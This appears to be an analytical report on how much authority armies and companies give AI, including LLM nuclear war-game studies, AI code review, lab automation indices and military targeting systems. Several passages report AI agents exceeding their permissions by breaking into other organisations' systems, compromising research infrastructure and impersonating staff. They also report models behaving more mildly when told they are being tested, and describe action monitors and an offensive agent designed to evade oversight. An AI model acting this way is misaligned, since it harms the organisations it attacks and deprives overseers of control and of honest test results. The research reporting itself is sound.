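Payne also added accidents. With a probability of 5% to 15%, the game replaced a nuclear-level action with one that was one to three steps higher, and only the side that had the accident knew about it. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a post on the forum LessWrong, counts 46 accidents and objects that they could only escalate a conflict. Accidents also caused two of the three all-out wars, after GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other. Payne reports this, but he also writes that GPT-5.2 "proved willing" to go to the top of the scale, which doesn't follow from escalation by accident.

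The post also criticizes the paper's headline figure, that models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of games. By the post's reading of Payne's charts, no model chose tactical nuclear use or anything more severe in more than 11% of its actions. Both numbers can be right, because an average game contained about 31 actions, counting both sides. If each action had an independent 10% chance of being nuclear, 96% of games would include at least one nuclear action. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) gives 95% as the share of scenarios in which models threatened nuclear strikes, whereas the paper reports actual tactical use.

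Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, think that models escalate because of their training data. The classic books on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and much less has been written about how to accept defeat. Governments also exaggerate in public how ready they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and the doubts that officials express in private rarely reach the training data. This explanation is plausible, but Payne's experiment doesn't test it. If it is right, developers might be able to reduce escalation by using different training data.

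Panda and Reddie also argue that games between models are no evidence of how people would behave in a nuclear crisis. That is a good objection to using models as stand-ins for human players, but it matters less to a commander deciding whether to trust a model, since she needs evidence about models. Still, we can't conclude from Payne's results that models are more warlike than people, because he had no human players for comparison, and people in war games don't face real consequences either.

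### The same question asked again

Jensen and colleagues tested eight models on 151 scenarios written by experts, including 76 about how far to escalate in a crisis. Each model picked from a fixed list of options and answered every version of every question five times, which produced about 380,000 responses. The models answered single questions and had no opponent, so the study doesn't replicate Payne's. Four of the seven authors work for Scale AI, though the results do little to promote military AI.

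In the escalation scenarios, every model chose to use nuclear weapons in under 2% of its answers. Threats were more common, at 8% to 22% depending on the model. GPT-5.2 took part in both studies, and in Payne's it used tactical nuclear weapons in 64% of its games. Part of the gap arises because the first study's figure is a share of answers and Payne's is a share of games. Each side in Payne's tournament made about 16 choices per game, and an independent 2% chance of nuclear use at each choice would lead to nuclear use in 28% of games. The rest of the gap may come from playing a long game, in which a model can fall behind, face an opponent that keeps escalating, and gain territory by escalating itself.

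The models were also inconsistent. A model's five answers all agreed on only 43% of escalation questions. On 24%, the same model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs but not in others. An officer who asked only once wouldn't know that a second try might produce different advice. Asking repeatedly would reveal this, but a consistent model isn't necessarily cautious. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the most consistent of the eight models on escalation and also chose nuclear use most often.

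The models' answers also depended on which country they were advising. They chose a nuclear threat or strike in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues don't call this bias, because countries have different nuclear doctrines. They didn't put the same questions to human experts, so the results don't show whether people's answers would have varied less between countries.

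Adding a single sentence to the prompt can also change a model's answers. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, to rate how willing they were to start a war, on a scale from 0 to 100. The prompt described five factors as either high or low: the probability of success, support at home, civilian victims, military victims and economic cost. Each model rated all 32 combinations ten times. The average rating was 20.7, but it fell to 7.3 when Chupilkin added the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values". The average fell for all 20 models.

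The added sentence also changed which facts mattered most. The probability of success had the largest effect on 17 of the 20 models without the sentence, while civilian victims had the largest effect on 12 with it. This happened mainly because the models gave less weight to success and public support; the weight they gave to civilians did not clearly increase overall. Chupilkin claims only that the models behave differently when told what a test measures, not that they were being deceptive. An army that mentions testing in its prompts could therefore approve a model that is milder in the test than in the field.

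Goldfarb and Lindsay use "judgement" to mean the part of a decision that they expect people to keep, such as deciding how many civilian deaths a victory is worth. Chupilkin's models gave a judgement when asked for one, but it wasn't stable. Whoever writes the prompt for a military AI system would therefore have some authority over its advice, and that person could be a contractor the commander has never met.

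### Whether commanders would hold back

These results give commanders good reasons not to let a language model decide when to use force. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have promised in some form to keep people in control of nuclear weapons, according to Jensen and colleagues. "No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos," Payne says in Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026).

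But commanders may give a model authority even when they have good reason to withhold it. Some leaders might want a model that escalates, because its aggressiveness could help them frighten a rival. Payne cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz which suggest that nuclear threats may be more credible when automated systems back them, because people then have less control.

Published war games could also make delegation less likely. Rival governments can read the same evidence that models escalate, and it could lead them to share a fear of accidents. That shared fear would make it safer for both to keep human approval. The evidence would help less if each government decided that only the other side's model was dangerous.

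Commanders could also hand over more than they intend. In *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024) describe demonstrations of AI assistants that identify enemy units, analyse intelligence, draft plans and send commands to vehicles, all through ordinary conversation. They expect operators to use such assistants for tasks on which nobody has tested them. An assistant's role could grow one request at a time, without anyone deciding to give it authority. Models already advise human strategists, as Payne told Axios, so a lot depends on what people do with the advice.

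### People who receive advice

In 2022, Horowitz and Kahn ran an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Japan, China and Russia. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's by checking its wings and tail against a guide. After five practice rounds, they did ten more with part of the aircraft hidden and a limit of seven or ten seconds. They answered, usually received advice that they were told came from either an AI system or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

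In that study, over-trust in AI followed a pattern like the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject are overconfident. Only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered both quiz questions about AI correctly. If the same pattern holds in armies, a short introduction to AI could do more harm than good.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with the 702 members of the original sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They measured mistakes in the easier rounds with AI advice, where participants could check the answer themselves. They sorted the outcomes into four types, including automation bias (following wrong advice) and algorithm aversion (rejecting correct advice).

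| | The AI was right | The AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person switched to the AI's answer | Correct use | Automation bias: 3.9% of cadets' trials, 9.0% of the public's |
| Person didn't switch | Algorithm aversion: 44.4% of cadets' trials, 45.1% of the public's | Correct rejection |

The percentages for automation bias look small partly because they are shares of all these trials, including those in which the AI was right. Kahn and colleagues estimated that when the AI's advice was wrong, cadets followed it 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%, after adjusting for differences such as age, sex and skill at the task.

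The figures for algorithm aversion are less reliable than those for automation bias. The 236 cadets did five easy rounds each, and four of the nine experimental conditions involved AI advice, so there should have been about 524 easy trials with AI advice of any kind. The paper reports 516, which seems to include trials in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. If so, a cadet who gave the right answer first and kept it would count as having rejected correct advice. The automation bias results avoid this problem because there were only two possible answers, so a cadet could switch to the AI's wrong answer only if her first answer was right and the AI disagreed with it.

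Trusting a machine too much or too little can kill people. The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 are a standard example of too much trust. Kahn and colleagues recount a case of too little: in 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner after rejecting their combat system's correct identification of it.

### What calibrated trust depends on

Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the advice is, so Kahn and colleagues also tested whether people paid attention to evidence of reliability. They described some advisers as having "undergone extensive testing and training" and others as still in testing. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when the adviser was described as well tested and 4.6% when it was described as still in testing. The public's rates were nearly identical, at 11.7% and 11.4%. Cadets made little distinction between AI and human advisers.

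But in the experiment, the descriptions were unrelated to whether the advice was right. The cadets were responding to a claim about testing, which is sensible if the people who test military software are honest and competent. If a supplier exaggerated, officers who had learned to respect test results could be easier to mislead than people who ignored them. Training officers to respect test results would shift some authority from the AI system to whoever certifies it.

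The experiment also can't show that training made the difference, as Kahn and colleagues acknowledge. The cadets were better at the task to begin with, getting 77% of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52%. That is barely better than guessing, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The gap in automation bias remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores and knowledge of AI. But the cadets all attended one American academy, were mostly men, and took the test three years after the public did, when AI was far more familiar.

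Real officers would face conditions that the experiment left out. Cadets received a small course credit for finishing, whether or not they were right, and misidentifying an aircraft harmed no one. They also gave their own answer before they saw the AI's. An analyst who receives a list of suspected fighters from a system like Lavender sees the machine's answer first and may never form her own, so the experiment could understate automation bias in practice. Armies could have officers record a judgement before seeing the recommendation, but this would take time, and saving time is a major reason to buy such systems. The experiment also didn't test whether people overlook a threat because the system hasn't warned them about it.

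More accurate AI could make the problem worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors when a system is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. Suppose an AI system is wrong in 10% of cases and an officer catches nine out of ten errors, so 1% of decisions go wrong. If the system improves until it is wrong in only 0.1% of cases, the officer might relax and catch just one error in ten, so 0.09% of decisions would go wrong. Most armies would accept that change, even though the officer would have much less real authority over the decisions she approves. Training might preserve some of that authority, but she would have to keep practising on errors she would almost never see in service.

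## How far companies have handed decisions to AI

Unlike the cadets who labelled aircraft, companies lose something if they trust a machine too much. Some software companies record who checked each piece of work and whether that person commented on it in writing. Those records are better evidence of who decides than the usual figures on AI adoption, which count every firm that uses AI for anything.

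### What adoption surveys count

The US Census Bureau asks a representative sample of American businesses about AI every two weeks. In November 2025, it widened the question from using AI in "producing goods or services" to using it in any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026). A bakery that used AI only to screen job applicants could have answered no in October and yes in December without changing anything, so a jump in reported use at that date isn't evidence that more businesses adopted AI.

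On the new question, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, finds that 18% of firms used AI around the end of 2025 and 22% expected to within six months. The share using AI stayed between 17% and 20% until early May, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported in August that it had reached about 22% by July. Firms had also predicted their own adoption well in the first half of 2025.

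The share looks larger when researchers count workers instead of firms, because large firms are more likely to adopt AI. Firms that used AI at the end of 2025 employed 32% of workers. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports a higher figure for individuals, about 41% of whom used generative AI for work in November 2025, probably partly because some staff use AI without their employer counting it. An employee who asks a chatbot which supplier to choose has routed a decision through AI, even if her firm tells the Census Bureau that it uses none.

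More large companies are scaling AI agents, meaning that they have got past experiments and pilots. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,719 people by the consulting firm McKinsey. Among respondents at companies with revenue above $1 billion, 40% said their company was scaling agents in at least one business function, up from 27% the year before. At smaller companies the share stayed at 22%. Even in IT, where agents are most common, only about 12% of all respondents reported scaling them.

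Financial gains have come more slowly. In 2026, 37% of respondents credited AI with any effect on their company's earnings before interest and taxes, the same share as in 2025. Job cuts have also fallen short of what companies expected. In 2025, 32% of respondents at companies using AI thought it would shrink their workforce within a year, but in 2026 only 14% reported that it had. Now 39% expect cuts in the coming year. Firms seem to predict their own use of AI much better than the job cuts it will cause, so the 39% figure deserves little weight as a forecast.

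Both surveys measure how much companies use AI but provide little evidence of how much authority they give it. A firm would count as scaling agents whether its agents sort invoices or pay them. Half of McKinsey's respondents said AI helps them make better decisions, which is the lowest step on the scale of routing decisions through AI, where AI only advises.

McKinsey comes closest to measuring how much authority companies give AI when it asks whether they have defined when a person must check an AI system's output. Companies that report gaining the most from AI are more likely to have done this, though only 92 respondents work at such companies and McKinsey sells advice on AI. The result is still some evidence against the idea that firms profit from AI mainly by removing human checks. But a rule about which outputs need a check also determines which ones don't, so these companies could be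 handing over more decisions than their rivals.

### Who decides during a coding session

Programmers adopted AI agents earlier than most professions, and their tools log what happens. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding agent, Claude Code, from October 2025 to April 2026. In a typical session, the person made most decisions about what to do, and Claude made most decisions about how to do it. The more a person knew about the subject, the more work Claude did for each instruction.

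This fits Narayanan's picture of people who stay in control while machines do the work. It also suggests that experts hand over more because they can specify the job better, not because they have stopped paying attention. But the line between deciding what to do and deciding how to do it is not always clear. Suppose a manager asks an agent to make a website's checkout faster, and the agent does so by dropping a fraud check. The agent has then decided how much fraud the company will accept, and if the manager never reads the code, she won't know about that decision.

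### Where the work piles up

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier, before the tools had spread so widely. Developers who used every kind of tool, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, wrote about 17 times as many lines of code. They saved 180% more bundles of changes and worked on 50% more projects, but released only 30% more finished software.

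More new apps appeared in most of the four marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues studied, but total use of new apps didn't rise in any of them. The extra apps may be worse, or people may need time to find them, and the researchers can't tell which from their data. The study also leaves out most of the software that companies write for their own use.

The bottleneck models predict this pattern. The estimated elasticity of substitution between AI's output and the human effort that follows it is 0.25, close to the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti assumed for the whole economy.

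But companies don't have to leave later steps, such as code review, to people. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company with several hundred engineers. In June 2025, its chief technology officer ordered them to double their output within a year, measured by the number of pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that a colleague normally reviews before they take effect. The company paid for unlimited use of AI coding tools, so conditions there were unusually favorable for AI.

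By April 2026 the average developer was making 2.09 times as many pull requests as before the order. Some of that increase came from company-wide changes, and He and colleagues' main estimate of the effect of AI is 1.46 times. The developers don't seem to have inflated the count by splitting their work into smaller pieces, because the typical pull request got larger. By the end, the company had labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI.

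The number of pull requests tripled, while the number of people reviewing code grew by only 50%. The table converts the study's percentages into rough counts per 100 pull requests the company handled in early 2025.

| | Before the order | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89 | 211 |
| Given a written comment by a person | 39 | 65 |
| Reviewed by no person | 11 | 99 |
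| Reviewed by an AI system | 19 | 260 |

People were reviewing more code than before and writing more comments, but the amount of code that no colleague reviewed rose ninefold. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month and roughly doubled the number she approved without comment. On nearly four in five pull requests, no reviewer left written evidence of having considered the change, though a reviewer can read code carefully and approve it without commenting, and the developer who asked an agent for the code may have checked it herself.

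This is the best available evidence that a company under pressure will hand approval to AI. The reviewers ran out of time, and AI reviewers took over part of the job within months, without anyone having to abolish a rule that people approve everything. Narayanan expects organisations to take decades to reorganise around AI, but this one changed an important procedure in under a year. However, it was a software company enthusiastic about AI, and it changed little else that He and colleagues could measure.

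The company may have been right to rely on AI reviewers. Developers didn't undo a larger share of changes than before, and in the weeks after an AI-written change they were no more likely to fix a bug than to add a feature. He and colleagues regard this as evidence against a sudden fall in quality, but they warn that their measures miss defects, outages and code that will be hard to maintain. The share of pull requests accepted is even weaker evidence of quality, because a lenient reviewer accepts bad work too. Planting known faults in the review queue would show whether the AI reviewers catch as many as people did.

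Two smaller results bear on Patel's forecast. Managers gained most from the tools, with 86% more pull requests, apparently because those who had written little code could now contribute. This counts against the idea that managers will disappear, although there were only 42 of them. The gains were also larger in code the company had started since 2022 (44%) than in older code (12%), which is some evidence that new companies would have an advantage.

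*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Duma et al., 2026) reports that many AI-written pull requests receive no review, and that AI agents do much of the reviewing that takes place. The people involved are often steering the agent that wrote the code instead of judging the code independently. However, Zhong and colleagues examined 278,790 review conversations and found that people go through 11.8% more rounds of review when the code comes from AI, so reviewers who do engage seem to be slightly more demanding of AI's code than of their colleagues'.

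### How Anthropic measures its own automation

The AI laboratories are the most automated firms on record, and human review limits them too. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that review has become the constraint inside Anthropic as Claude writes more code.

In September 2026 Anthropic published an R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of its research and development Claude does. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the index uses a six-level scale from Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0, where AI does nothing, to AL5, where AI finds a problem, solves it and puts the solution to use with no person involved. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises.

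Anthropic rated the work from internal records, such as staff Slack messages. Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none of the work measured had reached AL5.

The levels describe how much of the work AI does, so the 26% figure is not the share of Anthropic's decisions that Claude makes. "Supervises" could mean that a person approves each change or only looks at the result at the end of the week. AL4 could therefore belong at the second or third step of the scale in this report's opening section. Still, a rise from 1% to 26% in six months is fast enough that supervisors must be working differently, even if they still have the right to decide.

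Anthropic also used its own models to make the ratings. A model could overrate Claude's part in a project because the chat logs contain more of Claude's text than of the thinking people did before typing. It could also miss AI work that nobody mentioned on Slack. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of having AI evaluate AI, and that laboratories have no standard method for these measurements.

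The index is probably an improvement on the staff survey Anthropic relied on in an earlier risk report. METR (2026) concluded that the survey results provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because the sample was small and people find it hard to give calibrated answers to such questions. Work records avoid some of those problems, but outsiders can't check them. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* points out that nearly all the evidence on this subject comes from what companies choose to release.

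### How often OpenAI's researchers step in

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how often a person had to intervene in coding agents' work, which is closer to a measure of authority. OpenAI used an AI classifier to sort its researchers' requests to the agents by how long a person would need for the task and whether the agent succeeded. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention.

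The statistic covers only successful tasks. If agents succeeded at 60% of tasks, and people intervened in 55% of those successes, then agents completed only 27% of all tasks on their own. OpenAI also left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, and those may be the ones where human judgement matters most. On the other hand, a researcher might intervene because she changed her mind about what she wanted, which would count against the agent even though it had done nothing wrong.

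By mid-August, these agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for each day worked by OpenAI's research staff, whereas before June their total had been below the humans'. A researcher who spent her whole day watching her agents could give each eight hours of their work about two and a half hours of attention, and in practice researchers have other work to do.

They are also expensive. At OpenAI's public prices, the median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day, or about $150,000 over 250 working days, and one in ten used more than $7,000 a day. OpenAI presumably pays less than those prices, but ordinary companies can't. A fifth of McKinsey's respondents said that running costs had limited their use of AI.

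OpenAI writes that people still set its research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to release a model. It reports that high-level planning makes up a minimal fraction of the text its agents produce. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because decisions take few words to state. If an agent writes 10,000 lines of code and then one sentence recommending that the team drop an experiment, almost none of its text is planning, but that sentence could matter more than the code.

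A shift in whom researchers ask for advice may better indicate where authority is going than more visible changes do. OpenAI's researchers used to take technical problems to colleagues at office hours or in an internal channel. Attendance and posts have fallen, and one team has stopped holding office hours because researchers now ask agents. The agents became the first source of advice without anyone giving them authority over these questions, and a colleague who might have said that the whole experiment was a bad idea no longer hears about it.

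People still seem to decide how to divide computing power between capability and safety, as MacAskill and Davidson expected. Anthropic conservatively estimates that it devoted about 6% of its research computing to safety in one week of July. OpenAI next aims to build a system that Fortune (2026) says could set its own research questions with less human input. If OpenAI succeeds, agents will begin to take over the decisions that it now lists as human ones.

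### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work in 2026 after AI agents exceeded their permissions, in some cases by breaking into other organisations' computer systems. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. In September it announced a broader pause on training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, the Associated Press reported. Anthropic said in August that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks.

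People made these decisions, which slowed the companies down. A chief executive who was in charge only "on paper" could not have stopped the training of her company's most valuable product. So people at the top of the most automated firms still have real as well as formal authority.

Their control over single actions was much weaker. A veto over a whole training programme is valuable, but it can't undo a break-in by agents. On 20 July, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. The people who were supposed to be able to stop the agents found out too late.

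The July shutdown sharply reduced the computing power that OpenAI used for reinforcement learning, but a separate restriction in August held back one model much more than the company as a whole. On 7 August, OpenAI tightened its rules for Astra, then its most advanced model, because early tests suggested that it might have dangerous hacking abilities. In the following week, the computing power for training and experiments on Astra-class models fell by 59%, while computing power for other models rose by 17%. OpenAI calculates that this rise made up for about 85% of the fall. Astra-class models must have used about a quarter of the total beforehand, so the total fell by only about 2%. Moving work to weaker models may well have been safer, even though total use barely changed.

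Events since then suggest that the pauses were temporary. At the end of November, Andon Labs gave GPT-6.2 Astra bank accounts and web hosting for its trial of AI-run businesses. Either OpenAI had lifted its September pause on tool use by then, or the pause didn't cover that model. Agents were also still overstepping. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a report on three incidents in October, in which agents probed the institute's website and impersonated staff during an evaluation by an outside company, Trajectory Labs, but obtained no private data.

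A temporary pause could still succeed if the companies used the time to fix the problem. OpenAI said it would resume only with additional safeguards, and it reports that it now demands stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training. But a company that pauses until it is certain the problem is fixed may fall behind a rival. According to The Next Web, Anthropic makes this argument and wants laboratories in several countries to be able to slow down together under a system that each can verify. Without such a system, the length of a pause will depend partly on how long the company's leaders think they can stop without falling behind.

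It will also depend on whether anyone notices that a pause is needed. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on the platform that Anthropic's researchers and engineers use most. A monitoring system checked every action before the agent could carry it out. It made more than a billion decisions that month and blocked over 21,000 actions, or one in 47,000. A second system read the records afterwards and flagged about 100,000 a week for further automated review. About 50 of the most serious cases a week reached a person.

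People can properly study 50 cases a week, and engineers also watch their own agents. The low blocking rate, like a low override rate, doesn't show by itself whether the monitor works. Automated systems choose the 50 cases from about 100,000, so whoever decides on the next pause will depend on software to pick out the warning signs.

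## How far armed forces have handed decisions to AI

Some software companies have let researchers study who reviews their code, but armed forces release almost nothing comparable. Outsiders rely on official statements, contract notices, court files and leaks, from which they can learn much more about which systems exist than about how carefully people check them.

People have also given up far more control over some kinds of military work than others. The table shows where four kinds fall on the four-step scale, which runs from AI that only advises (step 1) to AI that acts with no person in the decision path (step 4).

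| Function | Who decides now | Main examples | Step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | Staff, often starting from an AI draft | GenAI.mil | 1 |
| Intelligence and targeting | Officers, from targets or options that software proposes | Maven, Agent Network, Lavender | 1 or 2 |
| Weapons in flight | The operator until the weapon locks on to a target, then the software | Ukrainian attack drones | 3, or 4 once the link fails |
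| Command | Commanders, using information that software has combined | The US Army's new command network | 1 |

### Office work

The US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, offers its staff commercial AI models through a portal called GenAI.mil. Mehr News, an Iranian agency citing the technology site Engadget, reported that 1.2 million of them had used Google's chatbot there since December 2025, entering 40 million prompts, an average of about 33 each. Only about 26,000 people had completed AI training.

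Staff also build their own agents without writing code. They made more than 103,000 in under five weeks and ran about 180,000 sessions a week, according to TechRadar's *Le Pentagone déploie plus de 20 000 agents IA par semaine*. That averages fewer than two sessions a week per agent, so most of the agents can't be in daily use. The popular ones draft after-action reports, prepare formal estimates and review financial documents.

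Captain Ryan Hetrick, who leads the Pentagon's GenAI task force, said that one agent cut a cyber task from 100 hours to 15 and another cut a reporting task from 20 minutes to 90 seconds, according to MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*. But he was describing his own team's successes. In Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026), an anonymous official said they couldn't build agents or connect GenAI.mil to an inbox, and needed four hours on government systems for work that took 20 minutes at home with Claude. Many of the 103,000 "agents" may therefore be closer to saved instructions than to systems that carry out a job by themselves.

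People still decide what to sign and send, but another official told Vincent that staff may not bring in a document unless they have run it through AI. This rule routes a lot of thinking through AI without changing anyone's formal authority. An after-action report influences what an army believes went wrong in a battle. One of GenAI.mil's ready-made agents checks whether proposed actions fit the national defence strategy. If an officer quietly drops an idea because the agent flags it as inconsistent with the strategy, her superiors never get to decide on it.

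### Maven and Agent Network

Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon project to recognise objects in drone video. The system, built mainly by Palantir, now combines intelligence from many sources and helps staff find targets and match them with weapons. In 2024 Emelia Probasco, of the research centre CSET, reported that an Army corps using Maven in exercises could do with about 20 people the targeting work that took roughly 2,000 at a headquarters in the 2003 Iraq war. This supports advocates of agentic warfare, who expect smaller staffs to handle more information, but an exercise can't show how well the system would work against a real enemy's deception.

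The 2026 war with Iran offers limited evidence from combat. Mark Montgomery, a retired admiral now at a think tank, estimated that the US military was processing about 1,000 potential targets a day and striking most of them, with less than four hours before the next strike. He told CBS News, for *How the military is using AI in war*, that a human was still in the loop. His estimate is not official, and the Pentagon has not explained how it used AI. CNBC reported that the military used Anthropic's models to support operations against Iran, according to a repost in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). There is even weaker evidence that American forces used Claude in the January 2026 operation that captured Nicolás Maduro, the Venezuelan leader. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* relays an Al Jazeera report of this use but does not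 explain what Claude did.

Nobody has published how many people reviewed the Iranian targets. Ten full-time reviewers would have had just under five minutes per target, and a hundred would have had about 48 minutes, so Montgomery's estimate is compatible with either careful review or approval with little scrutiny.

The Pentagon launched a more ambitious system, Agent Network, on 25 June 2026. Its AI agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and use what they find to give commanders options within seconds, as Edwards explains in *Pentagon Launches ‘Agent Network’ to Advance AI-Enabled Battle Management* (2026). The first uses will be military decision-making and predictive targeting, according to MeriTalk. The American commands for the Pacific, Latin America and Europe are partners in the project.

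Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, promised to keep "human judgment at the center of every targeting decision". That promise covers the final choice, but Agent Network's agents will prepare the options, so it will route decisions through AI even if no agent ever fires a weapon. Staff officers have always prepared options for commanders, but a commander can ask her officers why they rejected a plan, and she knows from experience which of them are too cautious. She may not know as well how an agent tends to behave, especially if a software update can change it.

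Stanley also called the project "warfighting AI at operational scale" on the day it launched, although the agents still had to be tested and evaluated. So far, Agent Network is good evidence of what the Pentagon wants, but we can learn little from it about what commanders do.

### Lavender in Gaza

The most detailed account of how people check an AI system's targets in wartime comes from Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham published interviews in +972 Magazine with six Israeli intelligence officers who had worked with AI during the war. They said an AI system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. One officer recalled spending about 20 seconds checking each target, mostly to confirm that it was a man.

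At that speed, one person working eight-hour days could review all 37,000 names in about 26 days. According to the officers, the army approved this practice about two weeks into the war, after manually checking a few hundred of Lavender's selections and finding that about 90% were right. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people on it were not militants. Trusting the list was arguably the most important human decision, because it determined how seriously people took the thousands of approvals that followed.

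The Israeli military rejected this account, saying that Lavender was only a database for cross-checking intelligence and that analysts had to examine each target independently. The officers' account is fairly strong for a leak, since several people with first-hand experience gave it, but they were anonymous and no outsider has audited the records. The 20-second figure is one recollection from early in the war, not a measured average.

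If the officers were right, Israel kept its rule that a person approves each target, but in practice much of the authority moved to Lavender. Urgency doesn't explain this well, because a list of suspects doesn't require an immediate response the way an incoming missile does. The army could have spent longer on each name, but it would then have approved fewer strikes.

### The Army's cyber agents

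US Army Cyber Command began building a workforce of AI agents in April 2026, starting with a few roles such as data engineer, and has since mapped out an entire cyber protection team of agents. On 12 October its commander, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, said that all of the agents' work had a human in the loop "right now", MeriTalk reported. A governance board inside the command decides which tasks an agent may do unsupervised, according to Ceder's *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium* (2026). The command expects to give the agents more autonomy gradually as they prove reliable.

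This careful procedure lets the command retrain an agent that performs badly. It also lets the Army move up the whole scale one task at a time, without anyone making one large decision to do so.

Eubank said that an agent could do in two days what had taken an analytics support officer six months. The human teams check the agents' work daily, so each check would cover about three months of an officer's work. If a checker needed one hour for each day of that officer's work, she would need around 60 hours to check one day of the agent's work. In practice she would presumably check samples or the final result. That may be sensible for routine analysis, but it isn't what people usually mean by a human in the loop.

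The Army also wants agents that respond to attacks on its networks within limits that a human operator sets. It planned to award the first contracts for this work, called Project Griffin, to two companies in October. Scharre's argument about speed applies well here, because an intruder can do a lot of damage in the minutes it takes to find an officer.

Help Net Security's *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks* (2026) reports that Army Cyber Command and a defence nonprofit are developing an offensive agent that "must operate with minimal human oversight", according to the nonprofit's project page. According to documents for contractors that the news site The Intercept obtained, operators could set beforehand what the agent attacks and what triggers it. But the agent would send back as little information as possible to stay hidden, so people couldn't veto actions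 they didn't know about. It isn't clear whether anyone has built a working version. The documents describe a future tool, so they don't contradict Eubank's statement about the present, but his command wants more autonomy than that statement alone would suggest.

### Drones that lose their link

Most small attack drones in Ukraine need a radio link to a pilot, and jamming often breaks that link shortly before the drone reaches its target. Modules like the one from TAF Drones let the drone finish its attack without the link. In 2025 Kateryna Bondar, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reported that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to around 70–80%. At those rates, an army would need fewer than two drones per hit on average, down from five to ten.

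Gains like these give a commander reason to use drones that can finish an attack without a pilot, even if she doesn't believe that software judges better than people. The alternative is often a drone that crashes.

The number of drones with AI guidance is uncertain. In 2025 Auterion agreed to supply Ukraine with 33,000 guidance kits under a Pentagon contract. Ukraine was already making millions of drones a year, so that order would have equipped only a small share of them. However, other companies sell similar kits, and the numbers have probably grown since.

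People still typically choose the target. Auterion's kit can lock on from up to about a kilometre away, and a drone flying at 25 metres a second covers that distance in 40 seconds. If the link fails, the pilot can't react to anything that happens in that time, such as a civilian arriving or a soldier surrendering.

These systems are well documented, since companies sell them openly and soldiers on both sides use them. Their reported success rates are less certain because they come largely from people who build or fly the drones. The evidence that drones in Ukraine also choose their own targets is weaker still and comes mainly from manufacturers. Navies have long had defences that choose which missiles to shoot down, but a missile over open sea is much easier to identify than a soldier in a village.

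### Who commands

Commanders still make the decisions at division level and above. The US Army is testing a network called Next-Generation Command and Control, which combines data from drones, artillery and other sources so that every level of a division can see it. In Osborn's *Army Breaks "New" Ground Connecting Weapons Systems For War* (2026), Lieutenant Colonel Ruben Rangel of the 4th Infantry Division says the commander gets "the rawest, most up-to-date data" for her decisions.

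Raw data could strengthen a general's real authority, because she could check a summary against it. But she can't read everything a division's sensors collect, so she will mostly depend on software to pick out what matters. The performance claims also need caution, because Osborn writes in one place that the time from spotting a target to firing has fallen from minutes to milliseconds, and in another that it has fallen to seconds.

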